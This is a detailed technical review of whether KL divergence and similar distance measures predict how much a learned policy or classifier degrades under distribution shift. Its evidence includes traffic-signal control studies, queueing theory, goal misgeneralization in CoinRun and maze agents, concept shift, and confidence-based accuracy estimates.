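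MetaLight's performance stayed about the same for divergences up to 0.12 nats. In Scenario 1, which was 0.209 nats from the average training traffic, its travel time was 22% longer than that of a controller trained for that scenario. Taschin and colleagues conclude that performance clearly worsens with divergence. This is plausible, but there are only five data points, and most of the evidence for a decline comes from one or two of them.

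This also tests MetaLight's adaptation more than a fixed policy, since MetaLight learned from each test scenario before its travel time counted. Taschin and colleagues suspect that a handful of updates is too few when the best choices in the new traffic differ a lot from those in the old traffic. The estimated value of a choice depends on the estimated values of later situations, so corrections take many updates to reach earlier choices. In a separate experiment, travel times improved slightly with up to three updates, then rose again with more.

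### An unadapted controller and 30% more traffic

The controller with no adaptation is closer to the case this report is about, a policy applied to traffic it wasn't trained on. It did worst in Scenario 5, where it took 66% longer than a controller trained for that scenario. The main planned change in Scenario 5 was 30% more traffic, which movement shares don't measure.

It's unclear which scenarios this controller was trained on. Taschin and colleagues write that they trained it for Scenario 1 and then deployed it in the other four. If so, it should have been about as fast in Scenario 1 as the controller trained for that scenario, but it was 7% slower. Elsewhere they describe the 25 scenarios as the training set for both MetaLight and the ordinary controller, and when they plot travel time against divergence, they measure all the controllers' distance from "the training distribution".

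If the controller did learn from Scenario 1, its results contradict the claimed relation. The vehicle counts give the following divergences from Scenario 1:

- Scenario 2: 0.56 nats, with travel time 2% shorter than that of the controller trained for it
- Scenario 4: 0.55 nats, with travel time 12% longer
- Scenario 5: 0.17 nats, with travel time 66% longer
- Scenario 3: 0.16 nats, with travel time 10% longer

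The largest divergence goes with the best relative result, and the worst result comes at less than a third of that divergence.

If the unadapted controller learned from all 25 scenarios instead, these numbers don't apply, but KL divergence would still miss a large difference in performance between Scenarios 3 and 5. The divergence between their shares is only 0.002 nats, so any reasonable training pattern is about equally far from both, and KL divergence would give nearly the same forecast for each. The unadapted controller took 106 seconds in one and 245 in the other. Heavier traffic explains part of this, since even the controller trained for each scenario went from 96 seconds to 147, but the gap between the two controllers also grew from 10 seconds to 98.

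### Morning, midday and evening in Orem

The real traffic came from the junction in Orem whose morning and evening counts were the earlier example for calculating KL divergence. Taschin and colleagues trained on scenarios based on the morning peak in one experiment and on midday traffic in the other, and tested on morning, midday and evening traffic in both. The next table lists their travel times, in seconds, with KL divergences calculated from their traffic counts. It compares the unadapted controller with what they call reinforcement learning "with adaptation", which seems to mean a controller retrained for the test traffic.

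| Training | Test | D(train ‖ test) | Unadapted | With adaptation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Morning | 0 | 79 | 76 | +4% |
| Morning | Midday | 0.157 | 71 | 82 | −13% |
| Morning | Evening | 0.210 | 102 | 87 | +17% |
| Midday | Midday | 0 | 71 | 62 | +15% |
| Midday | Evening | 0.080 | 85 | 89 | −4% |
| Midday | Morning | 0.204 | 77 | 65 | +18% |

Taschin and colleagues call the evening the most difficult period because its distribution is very different from the other two. For the controller trained at midday, their own measure disagrees and puts the morning much further away. What sets the evening apart is mainly its volume, with 1,973 vehicles against 1,286 at midday, an increase of 53%. (They give the midday total as 1,251, which leaves out the 35 vehicles in the third movement.)

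With that correction, the results seem to support KL divergence more than the paper's discussion suggests. Evening traffic was slowest for every controller, as expected from its volume, but the midday controller was still faster there than both MetaLight and the adapted controller. In morning traffic, where the divergence was larger, it was 26% slower than MetaLight. The gap to a better-adapted controller seems to grow with divergence, even though travel time itself seems to rise with volume.

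The measurements may be too noisy to support this. If "with adaptation" means retraining for the test traffic, the original training period shouldn't matter, and the two adapted results for each test period should be the same. The evening results are close, at 87 and 89 seconds, but the midday results are 82 and 62. That 20-second gap is larger than any difference between the unadapted and adapted controllers in the table. The midday controller's 15% deficit in its own training conditions, where the divergence is zero, also suggests noise. The study reports one travel time per case and doesn't measure how much repeated training runs differ.

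The evening results also don't match the text, in which Taschin and colleagues write that the unadapted controller did best in both experiments. The controller trained at midday did, but the one trained on the morning took 102 seconds, longer than both alternatives.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance

A third study replaced KL divergence with Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and did more to separate shares from volume. In *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, Tonguz and Taschin (2025) argue that small changes in many movements may be harmless, while a large change in one can cause serious delays, so they wanted to measure the largest discrepancy.

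The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is normally the largest difference between two cumulative distributions, which give the probability of a value up to and including each point. That makes sense for ordered quantities such as speed. Traffic movements have no natural order, so the cumulative version depends on how engineers number them. For Orem's morning and evening peaks, different numberings give anything from 0.16 to 0.24. The formula that Tonguz and Taschin print for traffic avoids this by comparing single categories:

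KS = max over i of |P(i) − Q(i)|.

For the same two peaks, this is 0.204, from the sixth movement. But their explanation and one of their illustrations use cumulative distributions, so it's unclear which version produced the results.

They trained a controller on traffic at another junction in Orem from 7 to 8 a.m. on a Tuesday in March 2023, and tested it on four hours of traffic from the same day. Their "extended" travel time starts at a vehicle's scheduled departure, so it includes any wait for space to enter the road.

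| Hour | KS distance from training | Share of vehicles that got through | Extended travel time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 am | 0 | 98% | 74 |
| 9–10 am | 0.032 | 89% | 221 |
| 2–3 pm | 0.067 | 70% | 315 |
| 5–6 pm | 0.069 | 66% | 635 |

The distance ranks the hours perfectly but predicts travel time poorly, because the last two hours are almost equally far from the training inputs and one has twice the travel time of the other. Tonguz and Taschin recognised that the hours also differ in volume, so they then varied shares and volume separately.

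With the volume fixed at 3,978 vehicles, throughput fell and travel time rose as the shares moved further from the training shares. This is the clearest evidence in the traffic studies that a change in shares can harm a controller by itself. With the shares fixed, the controller did best at around 4,000 vehicles, close to its training traffic, and worse with either more or fewer. With fewer vehicles, it let a smaller proportion of them through, presumably because it met unfamiliar observations. Yet any divergence between the training and test shares is zero in all the tests that changed only the volume.

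The largest experiment combined seven sets of shares with 13 volumes between 4,000 and 7,000 vehicles, for 91 scenarios. On average, an increase of 0.02 in KS distance went with 42% longer travel time and 3.7% lower throughput. Adding 500 vehicles had a larger effect, with 76% longer travel time and 4.3% lower throughput.

Tonguz and Taschin report that at a KS distance of 0.02, the absolute differences between the shares add up to 12%. The total variation distance is half of that, 0.06, so by Pinsker's inequality the KL divergence is at least 2 × 0.06² = 0.007 nats. The exact figure depends on which movements changed. If all eight had equal shares and each changed by 1.5 percentage points, it would be almost exactly 0.007 nats.

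MetaLight, by contrast, performed steadily up to 0.12 nats. It could adapt to the test traffic, and it faced far fewer vehicles, which matters because congestion magnifies small changes. But the rate of 42% per 0.02 nats doesn't hold for an unadapted controller in the MetaLight study either. The morning and evening peaks there are about 0.2 nats apart, so a straight line at that rate predicts travel times more than 400% longer. With the controller trained on the morning peak, travel time rose by only 29%, from 79 seconds to 102, even with 60% more vehicles.

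The scale is also uncertain. An appendix gives distances up to 0.12 for this experiment, in steps of 0.02. The main text and the plot legend give the same number of steps, but from 0 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1. If the second scale is correct, the 42% may correspond to an increase of 0.1, which would be much less alarming.

Tonguz and Taschin suggest that a transport department could stop using a controller when the KS distance reaches 0.04, where travel time roughly doubles. The evidence isn't enough to support a general threshold. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator*, which presents a measure built from KL divergence in both directions, advises against a common cut-off and recommends setting one for each use. A transport department would therefore need to repeat the tests for each junction and controller.

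### Twenty scenarios and the GEH distance

The most direct test of KL divergence came in November 2025, when Taschin and Tonguz compared it with a new measure based on the GEH statistic. Traffic engineers use GEH to check whether a simulated flow matches an observed one. For hourly flows A and B,

GEH = √[2(A − B)² / (A + B)],

and a value below 5 customarily counts as an acceptable match. Dividing by A + B means that a given absolute difference matters less on a busy road. The new measure is the number of five-minute intervals, over all movements, that exceed the threshold of 5.

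They generated 20 scenarios, each with 4,000 vehicles, that ranged from balanced to highly skewed demand. For each scenario, they trained a learned controller and tested it on all 20, for a total of 400 evaluations. They did the same with an actuated controller, a conventional controller that follows fixed rules in response to detectors. For each controller, they fitted a straight line to travel time against the distance between the training and test scenarios, using its 20 tests.

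Most of the lines fitted with the GEH distance were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the fit was generally better for the learned controllers. Most of those fitted with KL divergence were not significant. A line through 20 points must explain about 20% of the variation to be significant at that level, so in most cases KL divergence explained less than about a fifth of the variation in travel time. The same research group had earlier proposed using KL divergence, which makes this poor result more credible than another success would have been.

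Taschin and Tonguz attribute the improvement partly to finer data, since five-minute counts can reveal short bursts of traffic that hourly shares miss. This is a sensible argument for real junctions, but it can't explain much here because they gave every vehicle a random departure time within the hour and then assigned its movement at random. A movement's expected traffic was therefore the same in all twelve intervals, and timing differed only by chance. Total volume was also constant, so the scenarios differed by design only in their hourly shares, which are the information KL divergence uses.

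The way the distance is calculated is a more likely explanation. Each interval adds at most 1 to the GEH distance, so no movement can dominate. KL divergence has no such limit. In the direction these studies use, it can become very large when a common movement nearly disappears, even if the controller performs no worse. With highly skewed scenarios, a few such cases could make a straight line fit poorly.

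Fitting a straight line may also put KL divergence at a disadvantage, because the direct effect of a small shift on average reward scales with the square root of the divergence. It would have been fairer to use the square root as the predictor, or to report rank correlations, which are the same with or without the square root. Applying GEH to hourly counts and KL divergence to five-minute counts would show how much of the improvement comes from the data and how much from the distance measure.

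The printed definition of the new distance is also puzzling, because it drops the factor of 2 and applies the formula to five-minute counts instead of hourly flows. If vehicles arrive at random and traffic hasn't changed, the difference between two such counts, a and b, has a standard deviation of about √(a + b). The printed formula, |a − b| / √(a + b), therefore gives the difference as a number of standard deviations, and a threshold of 5 almost never gives a false alarm. A count of 30 would have to rise to 84 to exceed it.

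Converting the counts to hourly flows and using the standard formula would multiply the result by √24, or 4.9. The threshold would then be about one standard deviation, which roughly 31% of intervals would exceed by chance. Because this version would count a good deal of noise while the other counts only drastic changes, anyone using the distance needs to know which one produced the results.

With both measures, each line also mixes the effect of unfamiliar traffic with the difficulty of the traffic itself, because it holds the training scenario fixed and varies the test scenario. If skewed demand is hard for any controller, distance would correlate with travel time even if training made no difference, since skewed scenarios are also far from most of the others. Distance also predicts the travel times of conventional controllers, which depend much less on a particular training pattern, and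 this suggests that the difficulty of the traffic explains some of the correlation. Van Asch and Daelemans (2013) held the test data fixed and varied the training data, which may be one reason their correlations were much higher.

The existing data allow a better test. The 400 evaluations include 20 in which a controller was tested on the scenario it was trained for. Subtracting these travel times from the others in the same test scenario would give the gap in travel time between each controller and one retrained for that scenario. The results of Calderon and colleagues suggest that KL divergence might predict this gap better than it predicted travel time.

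### One research group and single junctions

Tonguz and Taschin co-authored all four traffic studies. In the MetaLight and GEH papers, both also list an affiliation with the company Virtual Traffic Lights. The company presumably has an interest in traffic control, but there is no sign that this biased the results. The MetaLight paper warns about deploying learned controllers, and the GEH paper undermines the KL measure the group proposed a few months earlier.

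A bigger concern is that no other group appears to have repeated any of these experiments. The closest thing to independent support comes from Kwesiga and colleagues, whose controller did worse on the more distant of two demand patterns, but they used a different measure of distance. Because the descriptions of the training data, scales and formulas conflict, even rerunning the original code would be very useful.

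The sample is also smaller than it seems. The 91 scenarios in the KS study all test a controller trained on one hour of traffic at one junction. The 400 evaluations per controller type in the GEH study reuse the same 20 scenarios, so they provide far less evidence than 400 independent evaluations would. The MetaLight, KS and GEH experiments each simulate one junction at a time. In a network, a controller's choices change the traffic that reaches the next junction, so even the movement shares would depend partly on the policies in use.

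## Why a small divergence can go with a large loss of performance

The traffic studies contain several cases of a small divergence with a large loss. Noise could explain some of them, but there are also systematic reasons to expect such cases. Predicting a small loss from a small divergence relies on three premises:

1. The categories record everything about the inputs that matters for performance.
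2. The relation between inputs and outcomes is the same in testing as in training.
3. Performance responds evenly to changes in the inputs, so shifts with similar divergences cost similar amounts.

If any of these is false, the policy may still do well, but the small divergence is no longer a good reason to expect that.

### Omitted volume and timing

Movement shares do not measure how much traffic there is or when it arrives. In one scenario in the MetaLight study, for example, they did not reflect a 30% increase in traffic, and the unadapted controller took 66% longer than one trained for that scenario.

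Timing can matter just as much, even when the hourly shares stay the same. Suppose 120 vehicles turn left in an hour, and the controller's usual green time lets five through per minute. If they arrive evenly, at two per minute, no lasting queue forms. If they all arrive within ten minutes and the controller doesn't lengthen the green, the queue grows to 70 vehicles and takes another 14 minutes to clear, which adds an average wait of seven minutes.

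Finer categories can reveal a shift that coarser ones hide, because merging categories can reduce the divergence but never increase it. For the ten-minute burst, sorting the left-turning vehicles by five-minute interval gives a D(test ‖ train) of ln 6, or 1.79 nats. Taschin and Tonguz use five-minute counts for this reason, but they acknowledge that some of their scenarios still fit poorly and that other factors must be involved.

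Finer categories also make the estimate less accurate. Dividing eight movements into one-minute intervals gives 480 categories. With the 1,236 vehicles in Orem's morning peak, sampling noise alone would add about 0.19 nats, nearly as much as the difference between the morning and evening peaks.

However the vehicles are categorized, their shares add up to 1, so comparing those shares can't detect a change in total volume. One way to include volume is to classify seconds instead of vehicles, with "no arrival" as a ninth category. If a vehicle arrives in 30% of seconds in training and 39% in testing, and the movement shares stay the same, D(train ‖ test) is 0.018 nats per second instead of zero.

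### A moved coin

A traffic engineer would think of volume and timing, but it can be much harder to guess which features a learned policy relies on. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in a random accessible place for testing, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

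The divergence between training and test scenery, such as the platforms and enemies, would be zero because the same program generated both. The agent still handled the scenery well, but it had learned to move right, which earned the same reward in training as going to the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where a policy stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the moved coin as its example of the problem.

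Success rates can understate the failure, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have gained those 3.63 points just by avoiding monsters and lava better.

Finer categories would help here too. If they included the coin's position, D(test ‖ train) would be infinite, because most of the test positions never occurred in training. But someone would have to think of recording the position, and recording every feature that might matter would bring back the estimation problem, with far more categories than in the traffic example.

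Even when the divergence includes the coin's position, it doesn't determine the loss of performance. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. D(test ‖ train) is finite in that case, but it can be as high as ln 50, or 3.9 nats. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the training coins over the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere, even though D(test ‖ train) was still infinite, as it was for the agent that ignored the coin.

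Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested this more systematically in three simple mazes. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner during training, so going to the corner nearly always works. They varied the share of training levels in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour, from 0.001% to 10%, and tested only on such levels. If levels are divided into just these two types, D(test ‖ train) is ln(1/share), which falls from 11.5 nats to 2.3 as the share rises.

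With ordinary training, the policy needed a share of about 10% to learn the right goal in two of the mazes, but only 1% in the third, where the cheese usually lies on a dish. At a 1% share, the divergence was 4.6 nats in all three mazes, yet the policy performed well in the third and showed goal misgeneralisation in the other two.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that repeatedly select the levels where the policy's return falls furthest below the best possible. In the maze with cheese in the corner, these methods worked when the rare levels made up 1% of the original distribution. They train the policy on rare levels more often than sampling from that distribution would, so a divergence calculated from it overstates how unfamiliar the test levels are to the policy.

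### When the same input leads to a different outcome

As the chain rule shows, a divergence between inputs can be zero however much the outcomes change.

Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, prove that concept shift makes some error unavoidable. They label each case as training or test data, and measure concept shift as how much information the outcome gives about this label once the input is known. A model's error is the average KL divergence of the true outcome probabilities from the model's predictions. For any model,

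training error + test error ≥ concept shift / (1 − α),

where α is the smaller of the training and test data's shares of all cases.

In an earlier example, 60% of heavy queues cleared within one green in training but only 5% in testing. With equal amounts of training and test data, a model's training and test errors for heavy queues must add up to at least 0.39 nats. A model with no training error predicts 60%, so its test error is 0.70 nats. More data from the same training conditions can't reduce that error.

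*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos et al., 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which an agent's camera becomes mirrored. Before the change, the agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the correct side. Afterward, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and its camera shows the opposite side. The agent observes "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so the KL divergence between the two observation distributions is zero. If the task is to move to the other side, a policy that always chose correctly before the change will always choose wrongly after it. The problem may not show up in the observations until the agent moves and sees itself going the wrong way.

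### Five changes in one gridworld

The mirrored camera example comes from a broader classification by Wibowo and colleagues. They divide each step of interaction into five components, any of which can change: the starting state, how a state produces an observation, how a device carries out the policy, the dynamics of the environment, and the reward.

They tested one change of each kind in a grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles, where an agent that sees only the cells around it has to reach a target. They used three learning algorithms: DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly. The change came after episode 250, and training continued until episode 400. The table shows the success rate in the 150 episodes after the change, averaged over five runs. The number in brackets is the paper's "shift adaptation score", which runs from 0 to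 1 and combines success before and after the change, success at the end, and the speed of recovery.

| Component | Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Last 50 episodes before the change | 95.8% | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| Starting state | Agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom | 55.3% (0.449) | 72.4% (0.716) | 59.3% (0.569) |
| Observation | View shifts by one cell in both directions | 44.0% (0.530) | 55.6% (0.578) | 75.6% (0.733) |
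| Dynamics | Obstacles move one cell per step | 80.4% (0.837) | 58.5% (0.446) | 45.8% (0.386) |
| Reward | Smaller rewards and penalties for the target and obstacles, larger cost per move | 74.7% (0.657) | 62.6% (0.605) | 67.9% (0.544) |
| Policy implementation | Device rounds the numbers that determine the choice | 86.7% (0.756) | 82.0% (0.736) | 80.7% (0.777) |

The KL divergence between training and test starting positions would be infinite for the first change, which altered those positions, and zero for the other four. Yet each algorithm had a lower success rate after at least one of those four than after the first. DQN did worst when the view shifted. PPO did worst when the obstacles began to move, which was one of the changes that hurt DQN least.

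These results are weaker evidence about a fixed policy than they seem, because the agents kept learning. For instance, a new reward can't affect the success rate of a policy that has stopped learning. The paper also reports the immediate effect of each change, but it measures success as a moving average over 50 episodes. A single episode can move that average by at most two percentage points, so the immediate effects all look tiny. The scores also vary a lot between runs.

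Wibowo and colleagues cite results for fixed policies from the benchmark Robust Gymnasium. A policy trained with PPO to control a simulated running robot had an average return of 5,751. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to the observations reduced this to 901, while adding noise with the same standard deviation to the actions reduced it only to 3,790. As the paper notes, equal standard deviations don't make the two changes equally strong. But the distribution of starting states was the same in both tests, so a divergence between starting-state distributions would have predicted no loss in either.

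### The same traffic with different equipment

*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for traffic signals. It tests controllers in a simulated environment with the same roads and demand as the one they were trained in, so the divergence between movement shares is zero and the volume is the same. The two environments differ in the sensors, the signals' response to commands, the way vehicles drive, or the objective, in 33 settings across ten road networks.

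Performance fell under all four kinds of change. Delayed signals caused the largest typical loss. The controllers decided every 10 seconds, but their decisions took effect 20 to 60 seconds later, when the queues had changed. Rules against certain switches between phases did relatively little harm. Among the sensor problems, failed detectors reduced performance least and short-range detectors reduced it most. Each value comes from a single run, so small differences may not mean much, but the fall in performance was consistent.

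One response is to record more inputs, such as the signal's response time, which can turn concept shift into covariate shift. But Federici and colleagues show that extra inputs can also increase concept shift. If a school changes its opening time from eight to nine, queue length alone may predict the next minute's traffic as well as before, but the same combination of queue length and time of day now predicts different traffic.

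Checking outcomes is more reliable than measuring input divergence. A short trial would reveal delayed signals or a mirrored camera, but the divergence was meant to make such a trial unnecessary.

### Queues near capacity

Even if the categories include everything relevant and the relation between input and outcome stays the same, equal divergences can have very unequal effects. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and random service times, the average delay is

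1 / (capacity − arrivals).

At a capacity of 1,000 vehicles per hour, the delay is 36 seconds with 900 arrivals per hour and 72 seconds with 950. Increasing arrivals from 90% to 95% of capacity therefore doubles the delay.

The divergence between these two patterns of random arrivals, D(train ‖ test), is 1.34 nats per hour. At half load, an increase from 500 to 537.5 arrivals per hour has the same divergence but raises the delay by only 0.6 seconds, from 7.2 to 7.8, compared with 36 seconds near capacity. The divergence is calculated from the number of arrivals, so the difference in delay isn't due to leaving out volume.

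What limits capacity determines how much of the 36-second increase would occur under any controller. If the road itself limits capacity to 1,000 vehicles per hour, a retrained controller would be just as slow, and the gap between the two controllers would be zero. But capacity also depends on how a controller divides the green time. If a retrained controller could handle 1,020 vehicles per hour, its delay with 950 arrivals would be 51 seconds. About 15 of the 36 extra seconds would then be unavoidable, and the other 21 would be the gap between the two controllers. At half load, the same 2% difference in capacity changes the delay by only 0.3 seconds.

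So heavy traffic magnifies a controller's small weaknesses. Once arrivals exceed capacity, the formula no longer applies and every controller's queue keeps growing.

The formula gives the long-run average, and a queue at 95% of capacity can take more than an hour to approach that average. The increase during a one-hour peak would therefore be less than a doubling. Still, the general pattern matches the results of Al Rafi and colleagues, who found that the size of the loss depended on how congested a network already was, not on how many junctions it had.

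As with queues, a small increase in the frequency of rare inputs that produce very large losses can raise the average loss several times over.

If delay has an upper limit, Pinsker's inequality limits how much the average delay can change, but at 1.34 nats per hour it still allows a change of 82% of the range. It would be more useful to study the relation between divergence and delay separately at each level of traffic. A city could then treat 1.34 nats as harmless at half load and worrying near capacity, though it would need many more tests to create such a scale.

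### Class imbalance and noisy images

In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) report what looks like direct evidence that equal divergences can accompany very different losses. They trained normalizing flows, a type of image generator that gives every possible image an exact probability density, on pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals. They could then calculate the correct class probabilities for the generated images. The best possible classifier would label these images correctly 99.77% of the time.

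They took a network already trained on ordinary photographs, trained it further on 5,000 generated images, and tested it on 2,000 others. The test images were always balanced and free of noise. The training images had unequal class shares, random noise in their pixels, or both. The table gives averages over three runs. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and the noise column gives the standard deviation of the noise.

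| Class shares in training (%) | Noise | Reported divergence (nats) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 0.0001 | 97.67% |
| 40/35/25 | 0 | 0.018 | 97.58% |
| 50/30/20 | 0 | 0.070 | 97.45% |
| 60/25/15 | 0 | 0.158 | 97.40% |
| 70/20/10 | 0 | 0.293 | 97.38% |
| Balanced | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 97.58% |
| Balanced | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 95.70% |
| Balanced | 0.15 | 0.0001 | 76.92% |
| 50/30/20 | 0.05 | 0.070 | 97.03% |
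| 70/20/10 | 0.10 | 0.293 | 95.65% |

Class imbalance hardly affected accuracy, which stayed between 97.4% and 97.7%, while the strongest noise cut it to about 77%. Khorasani and colleagues describe the two shifts in the main text as having comparable divergences. They also report that a linear fit of accuracy loss against divergence has an R² of 0.042, so divergence explains about 4% of the variation in accuracy loss. They conclude that the type of shift matters far more than its size.

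According to the appendix, the reported divergence covers only the class shares, which noise doesn't change, and this undermines the comparison. The balanced set with the strongest noise therefore has a divergence of 0.0001 nats, far below 0.293. For the sets with imbalance alone, the class shares give the full divergence because the distribution of images within each class stays the same.

The 4% figure seems to come from the same values. A regression over all 30 runs also has an R² of 0.042 when it is reconstructed from the published means and standard deviations, using the label-only divergences. Contrary to expectation, larger divergences go with smaller losses in this regression, but the slope reverses when the balanced set with the strongest noise is left out. So the figure mostly reflects that set's three runs, which have a divergence of nearly zero and a large loss.

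The full divergence of the noisy images is probably very large. A direction in which the noise is as large as the natural variation contributes about 0.15 nats, assuming both are normally distributed. Each image has 196,608 numbers. If the noise matched the natural variation in 1% as many independent directions, together they would contribute about 300 nats.

Accuracy fell by 21 percentage points while the divergence over class labels was nearly zero, because the labels left out what had changed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that equal divergences have unequal effects.

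There are other reasons for caution. The researchers changed the training data and kept the test data clean, whereas a deployed policy is usually trained on clean data and then receives changed inputs. Accuracy at the strongest noise level had a standard deviation of 13 points over three runs, so one very bad run could account for much of the drop. The experiment also used only two kinds of shift and synthetic images of three kinds of animal, and its ten settings are too few to estimate how well KL divergence predicts accuracy in general.

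### Large shifts without loss

The class imbalance results are more convincing, and they show the opposite error, a larger divergence with little loss of accuracy. The imbalance produced a divergence of 0.293 nats, more than that between Orem's morning and evening peaks, but lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. Adding the same imbalance to images with a noise level of 0.10 lowered accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.65%.

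The task was probably too easy for imbalance to matter. Even with a 70/20/10 split, the rarest class had about 500 images, and classifiers in another part of the study reached 92–96% accuracy with only 100 training images in total. On a harder task, a classifier might do much worse on a class with so few examples.

A shift can also be harmless. If a classifier is equally accurate on cats and dogs, its overall accuracy stays the same when dogs become more common, however large the divergence.

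The same shift can also be harmless for one policy and disastrous for another. Wibowo and colleagues compile results from RL-ViGen, a benchmark in which policies learn from images and then face altered scenes. In a group of simulated robot-hand tasks, the easier set of colour changes lowered the success rate of a method called SRM from about 67% to 59%, and that of another, VRL3, from about 90% to zero. In a driving simulator, mild changes in weather and lighting raised one method's return from about 90 to 98 and reduced another's from about 87 to 34. The training figures are estimates from published graphs, but the differences between methods are too large for estimation error to matter. A divergence between the training and test scenes is the same for every method, so it can't explain why the methods differ.

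Even the order of training can affect which objects an agent prefers. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, either in one stage or in two with different targets. They then placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second. When the two targets shared a colour or shape, reversing the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

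Both training stages had the same number of steps, so reversing their order doesn't change the overall mix of training mazes or its divergence from any set of test mazes. Agents trained in the two orders may still go to different objects. Brown and Young could predict much of this behaviour with a simple model of how each stage changes an agent's preferences. Their model uses the order of training, which doesn't affect the divergence between inputs.

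## Measures of shift that take account of the policy or model

Input divergence does not take the policy into account, so measures that also use the policy's internal activity, outputs or results might predict performance better. However, they all need more than records of inputs, and most of the evidence for them comes from classification, where every input has a correct answer, rather than from control.

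### Divergence between learned features

A neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, its features, and the final layer turns those into a choice. Comparing features instead of raw inputs requires access to the network's internals and some unlabelled test inputs. By the data processing inequality, the divergence between features can't exceed the divergence between inputs, because the comparison ignores any differences that don't affect the features. This helps if those differences don't matter. If a controller's features don't depend on the colour of cars, a change in car colours affects neither the feature divergence nor the delay. But if an agent's features in CoinRun don't depend on where the coin is, moving the coin won't raise the feature divergence, even though the agent will fail.

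Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared images by their features in two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They averaged the features of 100 images of one kind, scaled the average and each test image's features to add up to 1, and calculated the KL divergence of each test image from the average. Images of Turkish roads had consistently higher divergences from the average for Indian roads than other images of Indian roads did. Images of sleeping and standing cats had almost identical divergences from the average for sleeping cats.

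They suggest this comparison as a simple check before deployment. It can show that a classifier's features differ on Turkish roads, but not that the classifier makes more mistakes there. The bounds for input divergences don't apply, because the "probabilities" here are each neuron's share of the total activity, not how often each input occurs.

The same study also contains an example of features that barely reflect an important difference. In two language models that had not been trained specifically to detect hate speech, the average features of hateful tweets and other tweets were nearly indistinguishable. They were closer to each other than the average features of sentences about information security were to those of sentences about the theory of computation. A large increase in hateful tweets would therefore barely change the average features.

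In *Contrast transfer functions help quantify neural network out-of-distribution generalization in HRTEM*, Rangel DaCosta and Scott (2025) compare KL divergence directly with performance in electron microscopy. They trained over 3,000 networks to find nanoparticles in simulated images and tested them under different lens settings, for a total of 72,864 evaluations. To estimate the KL divergence between two sets of images, they trained a separate classifier to tell the sets apart and reduced its features to eight numbers per image. They report in the main text that large divergences correlate moderately with larger changes in performance, but conclude in the supplement that the divergence predicts neither the size nor the direction of the change in loss.

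One possible reason is that the features came from a different network than the one under test. Some networks also did better on the new images than on images like their training data, and a divergence can't indicate such an improvement. Rangel DaCosta and Scott got smoother predictions from two quantities based on the microscope's optics. The first measures how much the detail transmitted by the two lens settings overlaps, and the second compares the total information each setting transmits. The second can be positive or negative, so it can indicate an improvement. However, the approach needs a good theory of how the images form, and it stopped working when the particles' atomic structure changed.

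### Confidence and disagreement

A model's outputs are often easier to obtain than its features. *Failing Loudly*, a 2019 comparison of detection methods, found that the best way to detect shifts was with statistical tests that used a pre-trained classifier to simplify the inputs. Detecting a shift is easier than estimating how much it reduces performance. Several methods attempt that estimate using the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its chosen class.

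Guillory and colleagues introduced one of the simplest, the difference of confidences, in 2021. It takes three steps:

1. Run the classifier on labelled data from the training conditions, and record its accuracy and average confidence.
2. Run it on unlabelled test inputs and record its average confidence there.
3. Subtract the fall in confidence from the original accuracy.

If accuracy was 90% and average confidence falls from 93% to 85%, the estimated test accuracy is 82%. Unlike a divergence, this estimate is in units of performance, and it can be higher or lower than the original accuracy.

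Estimating accuracy from the change in average confidence fails when the classifier is confidently wrong. Suppose 20% of test inputs are of a new type that the classifier always mislabels with 99% confidence, and its accuracy and confidence on the rest stay the same. Average confidence rises from 93% to 94.2%, so the estimated accuracy rises from 90% to 91.2%, but the true accuracy falls to 72%.

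*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve estimates of this kind on image classifiers. It cites Guillory and colleagues, among others, as evidence that distances between training and test data often relate inconsistently to accuracy. Across the paper's experiments, the difference of confidences had an average R² of about 0.87 with true accuracy, but only 0.54 for some networks. When it was used to rank 45 tumour-detection models on tissue images from a new source, its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.05.

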